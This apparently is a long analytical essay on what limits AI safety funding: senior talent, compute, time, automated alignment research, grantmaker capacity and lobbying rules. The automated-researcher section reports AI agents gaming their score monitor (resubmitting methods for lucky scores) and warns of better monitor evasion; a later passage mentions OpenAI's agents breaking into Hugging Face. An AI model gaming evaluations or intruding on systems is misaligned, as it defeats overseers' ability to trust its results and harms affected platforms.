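At σ = 0.5, output never exceeds 200, however much donors give. When σ is 1 or higher, output has no ceiling, so a shortage of people makes progress more expensive but doesn't stop it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for researchers and computing power at AI companies. They got about 2.6 when they counted computing power directly, and about −0.1, which is statistically no different from zero, when they counted it in experiments at the scale of the leading models. The two results fall on opposite sides of the table. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and suggests asking research managers how much more progress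 they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Safety organisations could ask their own managers the same questions, and a donor would probably learn more from the answers than from the field's total budget.

### Researchers, managers and founders

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety, who described many talented junior researchers and too few senior ones to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so even organisations with money to spend mostly hire people who can already work alone. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions. MATS also trains researchers and asks for donations, which could bias the report, although the claim that juniors are plentiful does little to support its case for more money.

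Donors can try to recruit senior people with higher pay, but this is expensive. Suppose an organisation employs 100 researchers at $300,000 each and would attract ten more at $450,000. If it pays everyone the same, its salary bill rises from $30m to $49.5m, an increase of $1.95m for each extra researcher. If five of the ten come from other safety groups, the cost is $3.9m for each researcher the field gains. Coefficient Giving nevertheless encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

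Part of the shortage may be a lack of information about candidates. Employers told MATS that they rely mainly on having worked with someone or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that staff without recruitment expertise avoid risk by favouring people they already know. Money could help by funding the four-week work trials that some organisations suggested. These would let them screen four or five times as many candidates as current fellowships do, but they would still need someone to supervise the people they found. At a few large organisations, internal headcount limits kept managers from hiring even though they had room for more staff.

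Research managers are also scarce, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), because the job takes both management experience and some knowledge of the field, and most people who care about AI safety would rather do research themselves. Good managers don't need to be great researchers, so organisations could recruit them from other industries.

Job advertisements are consistent with this. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board. Of 349 leadership posts, 52% listed management among the main skills and only 8.6% listed research, so training more researchers would do little to fill them. But advertisements show which skills employers want, not how hard those skills are to find, and organisations fill many senior posts without advertising.

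There is less evidence on founders. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives researchers more status than people who start organisations, which drives would-be founders away. Its author runs an AI safety organisation, and admits both the conflict of interest and the lack of evidence. Coefficient Giving is acting on a similar view. Its staff say talent is the bottleneck, and in September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders with talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. The programme will test whether money can relieve the shortage, but only if someone later checks how many of its founders would have started something anyway.

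A further possible shortage, of grantmakers to assess proposals, would limit how fast any of this money moves.

### Computing power and access to models

Computing power is the easiest of these inputs to buy. In its autumn 2026 programme, MATS gives each fellow $8,000 of computing power a month, more than their $5,000 stipend. A donor who doubles this allowance can expect more experiments within weeks, though the extra ones may be less useful than the first.

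A donor can't buy access to an AI company's unfinished models and internal methods, although the company could grant it immediately. Much practical safety work consists of fitting a safeguard into a product without making it worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS, outsiders can't study this work, and companies tend to fill these jobs with engineers who already know their systems. Outside researchers can still learn a lot from openly released models, so the lack of access matters most for questions that depend on how the newest systems are trained and deployed.

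### Trust in policy

AI governance is short of people whom legislators and officials trust. MATS found that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how policy gets made. People learn much of this only by working in government, which is also where they learn to judge political timing and build relationships across party lines. MATS conducted fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, so this finding is more tentative.

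The job-board data suggest that employers want policy knowledge combined with other skills. Of 386 posts at public institutions, 55% listed policy, 48% listed research and 17% listed both. But more than half of these posts were at UK AISI, so they are weak evidence of what a congressional office needs.

Money can pay for placements in government or for lobbyists who already have contacts. A lobbyist may get a meeting within days, but a legislator who knows that a client is paying for the advice may trust it less. An adviser with no contacts has to earn trust by being right repeatedly, and a higher salary doesn't make the opportunities to do that come any sooner.

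### Time as an input

Calendar time is scarce. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire, expand and plan, so resources they receive today are worth more than resources that arrive in two years. EA Funds (2026), which is launching a fund for work on transformative AI, adds that large grants to established organisations depend on earlier, smaller grants that got those organisations started. Both funders are explaining why they want to spend quickly, but money spent next year cannot give a new organisation five years' experience by the end of that year.

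A rough model puts numbers on the trade-off:

progress = k × T × √N

where T is the time available, N is the number of researchers and k is a constant. Doubling the time doubles progress, while doubling the researchers multiplies it by about 1.4. A hundred researchers with four years achieve as much as 400 with two. Extending the four years to five increases progress by 25%, the same as having 156 researchers instead of 100 for the whole four years. If the model is right, policies that delay dangerous AI systems could be worth as much to alignment research as a large expansion of the field.

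The square root represents duplicated effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a more general version, in which the rate of progress depends on research effort raised to the power λ, the "stepping-on-toes parameter". Doubling effort multiplies the rate by 1.15 if λ is 0.2, by 1.4 if λ is 0.5 and by 1.7 if λ is 0.8. For alignment research, 0.5 is a guess. It is probably too low for a field of five people, because a sixth person may allow the others to specialise.

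The model's treatment of time is just as uncertain. It assumes that the fourth year is as productive as the first, but if researchers solve the easiest problems first, later years should achieve less. If returns were logarithmic in total years of research, doubling the time would add as much as doubling the number of researchers. Extra time helps more than extra researchers when work has to happen in order, as when one experiment's result determines which experiment comes next. Later years could also be more productive, since better AI systems make some safety research easier.

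Policy work can lose its value if it isn't done by a particular date. For example, an adviser who needs until April to win a legislator's trust can't use it to influence a vote in March.

### Whether training pays back in time

Training uses up senior researchers' time before it adds to the supply of research. The time until it pays back is

payback time = d + c/q

where d is the length of the training in years, c is the senior time it uses, and q is the research it adds each year afterwards. Both c and q are in years of a senior researcher's work.

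Suppose a new researcher does 0.4 times as much work as a senior one. If 80% of trainees stay in the field, roughly what MATS reports for its alumni, and half of those would have joined anyway, each trainee adds an average of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16 of a senior researcher's work a year. A mentor who spends one day a week on a trainee for a year uses 0.2 years of senior time, and one who gives up research entirely for that year uses a full year.

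| Senior time used | Payback time | Net gain after 2 years | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 years | 2.25 years | −0.04 | 0.44 | 2.84 |
| 1 year | 7.25 years | −0.84 | −0.36 | 2.04 |

Whether a programme produces useful results in time depends on when governments and AI companies make the decisions that research should inform. Forecasts of when AI could transform society range from a few years to several decades. Coefficient Giving says many experts now think this may happen within the next few years. It has set up a team to plan for that case, but also thinks most of its work is worth doing even if the transformation takes much longer.

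Someone who thinks it equally likely that two or twenty years are left should favour both kinds of training, which gain an average of 1.4 and 0.6 years of research. These averages treat a year of research as equally valuable in both cases, but it may be worth more if little time is left, because less other research will be finished by then. The training that uses more senior time stops being worthwhile if research is worth more than 2.4 times as much in the two-year case. For the training that uses less, the threshold is 71 times as much. The amount of senior time a programme uses can therefore matter as much as the forecast of how much time is left.

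Recruiting experienced people shortens the wait. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10m to help Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. They will have to learn a new subject, but they already know how to do research.

AI may also make newcomers' skills obsolete before their work makes up for the resources used to train them. The organisations MATS interviewed expect less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. If a trainee's work is useful for only three years, it adds 0.48 in total, which is enough to offset the training that uses fewer resources but less than half of what the other kind uses.

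### Automated alignment researchers

If AI systems could do alignment research, donors could buy research by the hour without waiting for people to train as researchers. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in smaller, openly released models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards.

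For each behaviour, other AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip, and shared the result with the others. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five public tests and calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the method had closed. It averaged the results so that a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and a monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

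Scores rose for all ten behaviours. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a test the automated researchers had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Five automated researchers running for 48 hours cost about $960 at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, excluding the chips, while eight hours of one human's time cost $1,200.

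Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, against 20% for the humans. The comparison favours the automated researchers because the human participants couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The 20% is also an average across the human proposals, and the best automated method did only 20% better than the best of them. Chen and colleagues say the study is not a direct comparison and suggest a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI systems search for promising methods and people refine them.

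In a further test, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The test covered only the same ten behaviours, and the starting version had already received some training with alignment data. The test also needed an unreleased model, so no outside group could have run it at any budget.

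### Whether money can now buy research

AI systems can partly replace scarce researchers on problems with good tests, which moves the limit to work that has no clear score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from UK AISI, argues that alignment research depends on judgements that people often get wrong, such as whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in use. Training AI systems to win human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems built from the same model may also make the same mistakes in their research, so a thousand results that agree could be much weaker evidence than they appear. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous system before that happens.

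Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such problems. Their monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts, but they warn that a system that evaded detection more actively could do more damage.

The value of automation therefore depends on how much human checking it requires. Suppose a project takes 900 hours of experiments and 100 hours of expert judgement, and a field's experts have 10,000 hours a year in total. If they do everything themselves, they finish 10 projects a year. If AI systems run the experiments and the experts only provide judgement, they finish 100. If checking the AI's work raises expert time to 500 hours per project, they finish 20, and at 1,000 hours they gain nothing.

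Cheap AI labour may reduce how much money a field can use. At $4 an hour, the labour for one project's experiments costs $3,600, so 100 projects cost $360,000, excluding computing power. At $150 an hour for human researchers, the same work would cost $13.5m. Once experts have no time left for checking, more money buys results that nobody can assess. Costs could rise again if researchers study failures that appear only after an AI system has worked for days, because each experiment would then take far more computing power.

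The evidence on what people will still contribute is mixed. MATS's interviewees expect that judgement about which research to pursue will become more valuable, and they report that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code. But the 30 automated runs that Chen and colleagues started from human ideas did no better than 30 in which the AI chose the direction. This result may not contradict the interviewees, because people had already chosen the problems and the tests in that experiment.

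In policy, AI systems can draft briefings, compare bills and answer a legislator's technical question overnight. This makes trusted advisers more productive, but it doesn't earn new advisers that trust. If an official reads ten briefings a week and AI tools raise the number received from 50 to 500, the average briefing's chance of being read falls from 20% to 2%. The official will probably rely more on familiar names, which makes existing relationships more valuable and new ones harder to form. Policy groups could test the benefit by giving AI research tools to a random half of their experienced staff and comparing how often officials return to each half with further questions.

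## Grantmakers' capacity and unspent money in AI safety

Large donors mostly leave the choice of recipients to grantmakers, who find projects, assess them and recommend how much to give. Vetting capacity is the number of proposals and founders that skilled grantmakers can find and assess in a given time. A shortage of vetting capacity can create a funding overhang, which is money that donors have committed to a purpose but that nobody can yet spend well because something else is scarce.

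### How a grant gets made

Grantmakers find projects by publishing requests for proposals, going to conferences, and reading new research and asking its authors what they would do with a million dollars. A single request can bring in 500 proposals, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed several grantmakers.

Grantmakers then investigate the plan and the people behind it. In AI safety, they calculate cost-effectiveness less often than grantmakers in some other areas, and rely more on their own judgement, their colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants. They may still estimate something narrower, such as the chance that a bill passes Congress. Applicants have reasons to exaggerate, so careful grantmakers also talk to the applicants' former colleagues and to independent experts. The grantmaker may then suggest funding only part of the work, or promise more money if the project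 reaches certain milestones.

Someone besides the main investigator usually has to approve a grant. At Coefficient Giving, which cut several steps from its process in 2026, a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one other person. It approved the first $10m for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. Julian Hazell, who worked at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years before joining the Astralis Foundation, says even very strong grants take work to approve. A project can look obviously good to a specialist but not to a senior colleague with many other responsibilities.

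Responding to applications is called passive grantmaking. In active grantmaking, staff decide that something should exist and look for a person or organisation to build it. For example, Hazell thought that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, could train people in practical policy skills. The institute had considered this, but it launched a fellowship only after he suggested it and recommended a grant.

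Luke Muehlhauser, now a managing director at Coefficient, says that active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar. His team closed its open call for AI governance proposals partly to make time for it. As a hypothetical example, a grantmaker could renew a $5m grant in three weeks, or spend six months recruiting a founder who then receives $2m. In a working year of 48 weeks, the grantmaker could move $80m through renewals or $4m through new organisations. But if other funders would have covered 95% of the renewals, both approaches add $4m of funding that would not otherwise have happened. The amount of money a grantmaker moves is therefore a poor measure of how much they add.

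### Who has the money and who gives it away

Manifund compiled these estimates of the largest AI safety funders' giving and staff, up to November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 |
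| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | 1 |

The figures for 2026 are much less certain than those for 2025. Longview's figure comes from hiring materials it has since taken down, and Astralis's comes from a job advertisement. By the autumn, Coefficient's public lists showed only about $287m in relevant grants for 2026, but they omit some of its largest grants, including the $160m for Resolution. Coefficient says it committed $352m to technical safety, security and field-building in August alone.

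The staff figures include people who work on operations and communications. In March 2026, Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and similar roles. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams alone, so the total by his narrower definition may now be close to 60 or higher. Neither count includes the part-time evaluators who make recommendations for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightcone Commons.

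### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose there are 45 grantmakers, the middle of Hazell's range, and each can place $25m a year. Together they can place about $1.1bn. If donors offer $2bn, almost $900m goes unspent that year. Any further donations would also go unspent, but hiring another grantmaker would allow $25m more to be granted. If donors offered only $1bn, the existing grantmakers could place all of it, so another hire would not increase spending, though a less hurried team might choose better grants.

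How long the money stays unspent depends on how fast the number of grantmakers grows. Hazell's rough count suggests that Coefficient's programme staff for catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26–36% a year. If capacity across the field grows by 30% a year and donors keep offering $2bn, the queue changes as follows.

| Year | Grantmakers can place | Waiting at the end of the year |
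|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.13bn | $0.88bn |
| 2 | $1.46bn | $1.41bn |
| 3 | $1.90bn | $1.51bn |
| 4 | $2.47bn | $1.04bn |
| 5 | $3.21bn | $0 |

Releasing $25m is worth less than $25m, because somebody would eventually have given the money away. Adding one grantmaker in the first year shortens the queue by $25m until it clears in the fifth, so $25m is granted four years sooner. If a grant loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, the earlier grants are worth about $15m in immediate grants. If the queue would have cleared after a year, they are worth only $5m more than waiting. An extra dollar offered in the first year is worth about 41 cents if it waits four years and 80 cents if it waits one.

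These figures are based on the assumption that all grants are equally good. But grantmakers probably pick the most promising proposals first, so an additional grantmaker would be left with weaker ones.

A queue also complicates the neglectedness formula, because R could be the $2bn that donors have offered or the $1.1bn that recipients get. The choice changes the estimated value of another dollar by a factor of about 1.8. Neither figure shows how much another grantmaker would add.

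### How severe the shortage is

In 2019, effective altruists had a similar argument over whether their movement was "vetting-constrained", meaning that donors had money and applicants had projects, but too few people could judge the projects. Hazell's figures imply that Coefficient's staff for catastrophic risks has since grown four- or fivefold, yet Coefficient still says that staff time is the main limit on its work. This may be because its budget grew even faster, or because an ambitious funder always has another area to investigate and so always feels short of staff.

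In May 2026, while recruiting for his team, Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30m in the first year, and plausibly more than $100m. He said that if Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient often finished hiring rounds with fewer new staff than planned.

The growth of Coefficient's technical safety team gives him some support. The team's headcount tripled in about a year, and its grants rose from $40m in 2024 to more than $140m in 2025, yet people at Coefficient judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had been running out of good projects, later grants should have looked worse. However, Coefficient was assessing its own work, and the field was producing more projects by then.

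Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found Muehlhauser's claim hard to reconcile with what he saw. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10m well, even by Coefficient's standards: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF hires people, sometimes including Alexander, to investigate for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to groups like these on common-sense grounds. Alexander asked why Coefficient can't do the same if this works, and said that SFF may be doing harm if it doesn't.

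Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient likes might still lack money:

- It may want funders other than Coefficient, whose money is easier to get.
- Its extra spending may do some good but less than Coefficient's other options.
- It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for Coefficient to investigate a renewal or expansion.

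Only the last two reasons are about vetting. The wish for other funders means that a dollar from somebody else can be useful even while Coefficient has plenty. The comparison with Coefficient's other options reflects ordinary diminishing returns. Coefficient had already funded almost all of Alexander's five organisations, so the question was whether they should get more.

An extra grantmaker adds less if the funder can top up organisations it already knows. Suppose a top-up takes almost no staff time and does half as much good per dollar as a project that a grantmaker has found and investigated. A funder with $25m to spare can then do as much good as $12.5m of investigated projects without hiring anyone, and a new grantmaker adds the other $12.5m worth. Holding the money would make sense only if the funder expected to find much better uses soon, or if the top-ups might do harm.

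Muehlhauser said that some of SFF's grantees had done nothing to worry him, but that he knew things about others that made him doubtful. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time on strategy and recruiting founders, while SFF mostly responds to applications. SFF's 2026 round offers evidence for both men's views. Twelve people working part-time recommended $63m in grants, more than $5m each on average. But the results came more than five months after applications closed, and the head of the company that runs the process said that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFF also withdrew one grant after learning of public statements by the recipient that it found objectionable.

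Alexander's own grants programme, which covers many subjects, funded 42 of 654 applications, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). He turned down some good ideas because he could not evaluate them in enough depth, and others because he did not have enough money.

The two sides also disagree about whom funders need. Hazell said that funders mainly lacked people with perhaps six or more years of experience. Muehlhauser replied that recent graduates had done well in general grantmaking roles, but that experienced managers had to supervise them. This need for supervision could explain why Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles in mid-October, a month after it said it was hiring aggressively, though it may have been between hiring rounds.

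Hiring an experienced grantmaker from another funder shifts the shortage to that funder. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced awards from two funding calls whose decisions were due that summer. The departure may not have caused the delay, but a programme with about two people working on AI safety has little spare capacity.

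### Moving money with less vetting

Some people would change how funders award money instead of hiring more staff. In ordinary grantmaking, a few people decide in advance whom to fund, so their work grows with the number of grants. A funder could instead announce a result it wants and pay whoever delivers it.

The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10m to the first private team to fly a craft that could carry three people to space twice in two weeks. Twenty-six teams spent a total of over $100m trying to win it. In an advance market commitment, funders promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn this way to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines that met a set standard. In AI safety, a funder could pay $50,000 to anyone who reproduced a paper's main result, or promise to subsidise independent audits that met a published standard.

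Prizes save grantmakers time but use more of researchers' time. If 25 teams compete for one prize, 24 may do similar work and win nothing. That matters more in a field with few senior researchers than in rocketry, where private investors paid for much of the work. A funder must also define success in advance, which is difficult in alignment because many important problems have no reliable test. Rewards for reproducing results avoid most of these difficulties because the task is clear and small.

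An accelerator still chooses which people to back but standardises almost everything else. Y Combinator, which funds startups, offers every company it accepts the same $500,000 deal, so a small group of partners can process thousands of applications without negotiating each one. BlueDot Impact's smallest AI safety grants work somewhat like this. They average about $3,000, the application takes 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. A mistake costs little at that size, but an equally light process would be much riskier for $5m grants.

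*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced another way to simplify grantmaking. The round offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project, and three reviewers aimed to decide within a month. Applications were mostly public, so other donors could read them and fund projects themselves. Manifund reports that 581 people and groups applied and 33 received money, an average of $30,303 each.

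Reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, and the round funded 33. If all 33 were among those endorsed, 58 endorsed projects went unfunded, and funding them at the same average grant would have cost another $1.8m. Money was therefore probably the limit in this round, while the largest funder said at the time that its own limit was staff. An endorsement may have meant less than a firm recommendation to fund, but a donor with $1.8m could have checked those 58 applications without reading the rest.

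Grantmakers can't place very large sums through small grants like these. Distributing $25m at $30,303 per grant would take 825 grants and, at the same success rate, about 14,500 applications. Coefficient has moved towards larger grants. Most of its grants above $20m for catastrophic risks date from 2026, when it also passed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot.

Lightcone Commons shares larger decisions among fifteen part-time evaluators. It first expected to distribute $15–25m in its opening round, but now expects about $45m. Evaluators receive a fee of up to 2% of the grants, or up to $900,000 on $45m. At that rate, paying evaluators is easier than finding ones whose judgement donors trust. Lightcone Commons had published no list of grants by November 1, so outsiders can't yet compare its choices with those of full-time staff.

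### Pledges and payments from AI wealth

The queue could grow much longer as people at AI companies become able to give away their shares. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates Anthropic's expected giving into three parts, valued below at the November 23 closing share price.

| Source | Value at $87.64 a share | What has happened so far |
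|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | Anthropic has put in the shares but given no timetable for payments |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | about $70bn | Most employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledges | about $118bn | The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders can't sell for up to a year |

Anthropic matches longer-serving employees' pledged shares three to one and newer employees' one to one. The estimate for employees is less certain than the size of the fund because it depends on an outside calculation of how much they have pledged. The co-founders have promised 80% of their shares, but Anthropic describes these promises in its listing documents as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

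Hiring grantmakers today could help spend money that is waiting because current grantmakers are busy, but it can't release locked shares. The new hires could still be ready when the restrictions end. Even then, many employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors the tax benefit immediately and let them choose the charities later. US law sets no deadline for paying the money out.

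Little of this wealth is certain to go to AI safety. Anthropic has said its fund might help workers affected by AI, including through payments to particular groups, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). The company has separately pledged $50m for San Francisco Bay Area charities, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and other local causes. Other donors may choose global health or animal welfare. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, warns that distributing philanthropic money is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

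By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, had announced $815m in commitments across all its programmes and paid nearly $200m. Its goal of $1bn in a year counts all approved grants, whether or not they have been paid. In June it said it was finalising more than $130m in grants for AI resilience, which includes model safety, biological and cyber threats, and effects on young people. By November 1 it had published no list of recipients. Manifund's figure of $250m for 2026 is therefore an estimate of what the foundation may give, and much of it could go to work that few people would call AI safety. The foundation also has other priorities, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50m for 163 local nonprofits that provide services, arts and journalism.

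Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370bn in charitable assets, which would produce $37bn a year if they paid out 10% annually. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, uses a similar figure of about $40bn.

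If 5% of the $37bn went to AI safety, the field would gain $1.85bn a year, as much as Manifund expects all the funders it lists to give in 2026. If each grantmaker placed $25m a year, the field would need 74 more of them. At a 1% share, it would need about 15 more. Nobody knows the share, so 80,000 Hours' forecast that AI safety will need dozens of new grantmakers is plausible but uncertain. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the author of the 80,000 Hours guide to grantmaking, so the forecast is not independent of the funders who are hiring.

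The value of the shares could also fall. Anthropic's share price dropped by about 10% between the close of its first day of trading and the close of its third. TNW points out that money for independent checks on AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. A crash could cut that money without making the companies' systems any less dangerous. In 2022, AI safety lost a large new source of grants within months of its arrival because of the fraud at Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Some people had already changed careers because of the grants.

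A donor who expects the new money to arrive can help now by starting organisations that will be ready to use it. Coefficient gives this as one reason for its faster spending. If the money doesn't come, those organisations will compete with existing ones for the same grants. An early donor could reduce this risk by giving a new group enough money for two or three years and asking it not to hire based on pledges.

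### A surplus of one kind of money and a shortage of another

US tax law makes money for research easier to raise than money for lobbying. Donors can deduct gifts to 501(c)(3) charities from their taxable income, but these charities may do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. 501(c)(4) organisations can lobby without that limit and do some election work, but gifts to them are not deductible.

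Suppose the deduction saves a donor 35 cents per dollar. Giving $100,000 to a lobbying organisation costs the donor the full $100,000, which would cover a gift of about $154,000 to a charity. The lobbying organisation therefore has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

Money already in a charitable foundation or a donor-advised fund generally can't pay for lobbying. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient's money, can't fund election campaigns and faces strict limits on supporting lobbying. Anthropic says its Public Benefit Fund will make no political donations, and US law bars the OpenAI Foundation from making them. A lobbying group could therefore be $5m short while charitable funds hold billions they can't give it.

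Direct gifts to candidates are even harder to increase, because the law limits each donor to $7,000 per candidate over a primary and general election. Even a billionaire can't exceed that limit, so recruiting more donors adds more than finding a richer one. A thousand people with modest savings can together give a candidate $7m.

Money can also be less useful when the funder has ties to an AI company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in people from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood had a $36.6m grant from Coefficient. If OpenAI's foundation had paid for Redwood's work, outsiders would have had more reason to doubt the findings.

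If accepting company money lets an evaluator do 50% more investigations but leads regulators to give each one 40% less weight, the evaluator's total influence falls by 10% (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). The loss would be smaller for a group that develops technical methods, because other researchers can test its methods regardless of who funded them.

Funders have responded in different ways. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies but by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it doesn't profit from companies that its policy grants might affect. Anthropic has given $40m in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That relieves a shortage of advocacy money, but opponents can point out that an AI company paid for the campaigning.

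These restrictions can make an outside donor's dollar valuable even when the field has more money than it can place. Coefficient has estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal spending on AI safety. Coefficient was trying to attract those donors, so the estimate may be too high. A donor could check it by asking which rule or conflict of interest stops Coefficient from funding a project, and whether another donor without that restriction has already offered to fund it.

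## Thresholds in AI policy advocacy

Even money that can legally pay for lobbying may achieve nothing. If a bill that would make AI companies test their models fails by one vote, the companies are no more obliged to test than if nobody had proposed it. This is a threshold effect, in which effort brings a return only when it passes some level.

Most contributions to such a campaign change nothing, because the bill would have passed or failed without them. A few make all the difference, so

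expected marginal value = (chance that the extra effort is decisive) × (value of passage)

Effort is decisive if the bill passes with it and would have failed without it. If an extra $100,000 has a 1% chance of being decisive, and the law would do 1,000 units of good, the money has an expected value of 10 units.

Campaigners have some control over the threshold, because they can weaken a bill to win votes. A bill worth 100 units with a 10% chance of passing has an expected value of 10 units, while a weaker one worth 40 units with a 50% chance has an expected value of 20.

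### A threshold between $2m and $10m

Suppose a law will pass once its supporters have spent enough, and the amount needed is somewhere between $2m and $10m, with every amount equally likely. The first $2m does not raise the chance of passage. Each later million covers an eighth of the range, so it adds 12.5 percentage points. At $10m the law is certain to pass, and more money adds nothing.

If passage is worth 100 units, a $4m campaign has an expected value of 25 units, or 6.25 per million, and a $10m campaign averages 10 per million. Between $2m and $10m, each additional million adds 12.5 units of expected value, so an evaluator who uses the average will always underrate it. The neglectedness rule is a worse guide. Unless others add more, the next dollar does nothing in a campaign with $1m, yet the rule implies that it does five times as much good there as in a campaign with $5m.

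Returns even increase if supporters can see whether the law has passed as they spend. If $6m has not been enough, the threshold must lie between $6m and $10m, and the next million has a 25% chance of reaching it. If $9m has not been enough, the next million is certain to reach it.

The constant gain of 12.5 points depends on treating every amount as equally likely. Someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude should instead give every doubling the same probability, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty. The table shows how many percentage points an extra million adds to the initial estimate of the chance of passage.

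| Belief about the threshold | $1m to $2m | $2m to $3m | $4m to $5m | $8m to $9m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m to $10m, every amount equally likely | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| $2m to $10m, every doubling equally likely | 0 | 25.2 | 13.9 | 7.3 |
| $100,000 to $1bn, every doubling equally likely | 7.5 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

With the widest range, returns diminish throughout, and the second million is worth about six times as much as the ninth. As with S-shaped returns, the rule works when the threshold could be almost anything and fails when people know it is well above what the campaign has. People often know something about the minimum, since a bill needs a sponsor, a competent draft and people who can answer objections at hearings.

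### Opponents and repeated votes

The amount needed also depends on how hard opponents fight. A simple contest model gives

chance of winning = own effort / (own effort + opposing effort)

One model treats policy advocacy as a lottery in which each side buys tickets. If opponents spend $10m, the first million spent against them raises the chance of winning from zero to 9%, and each later million adds less, so small efforts are the most productive per dollar.

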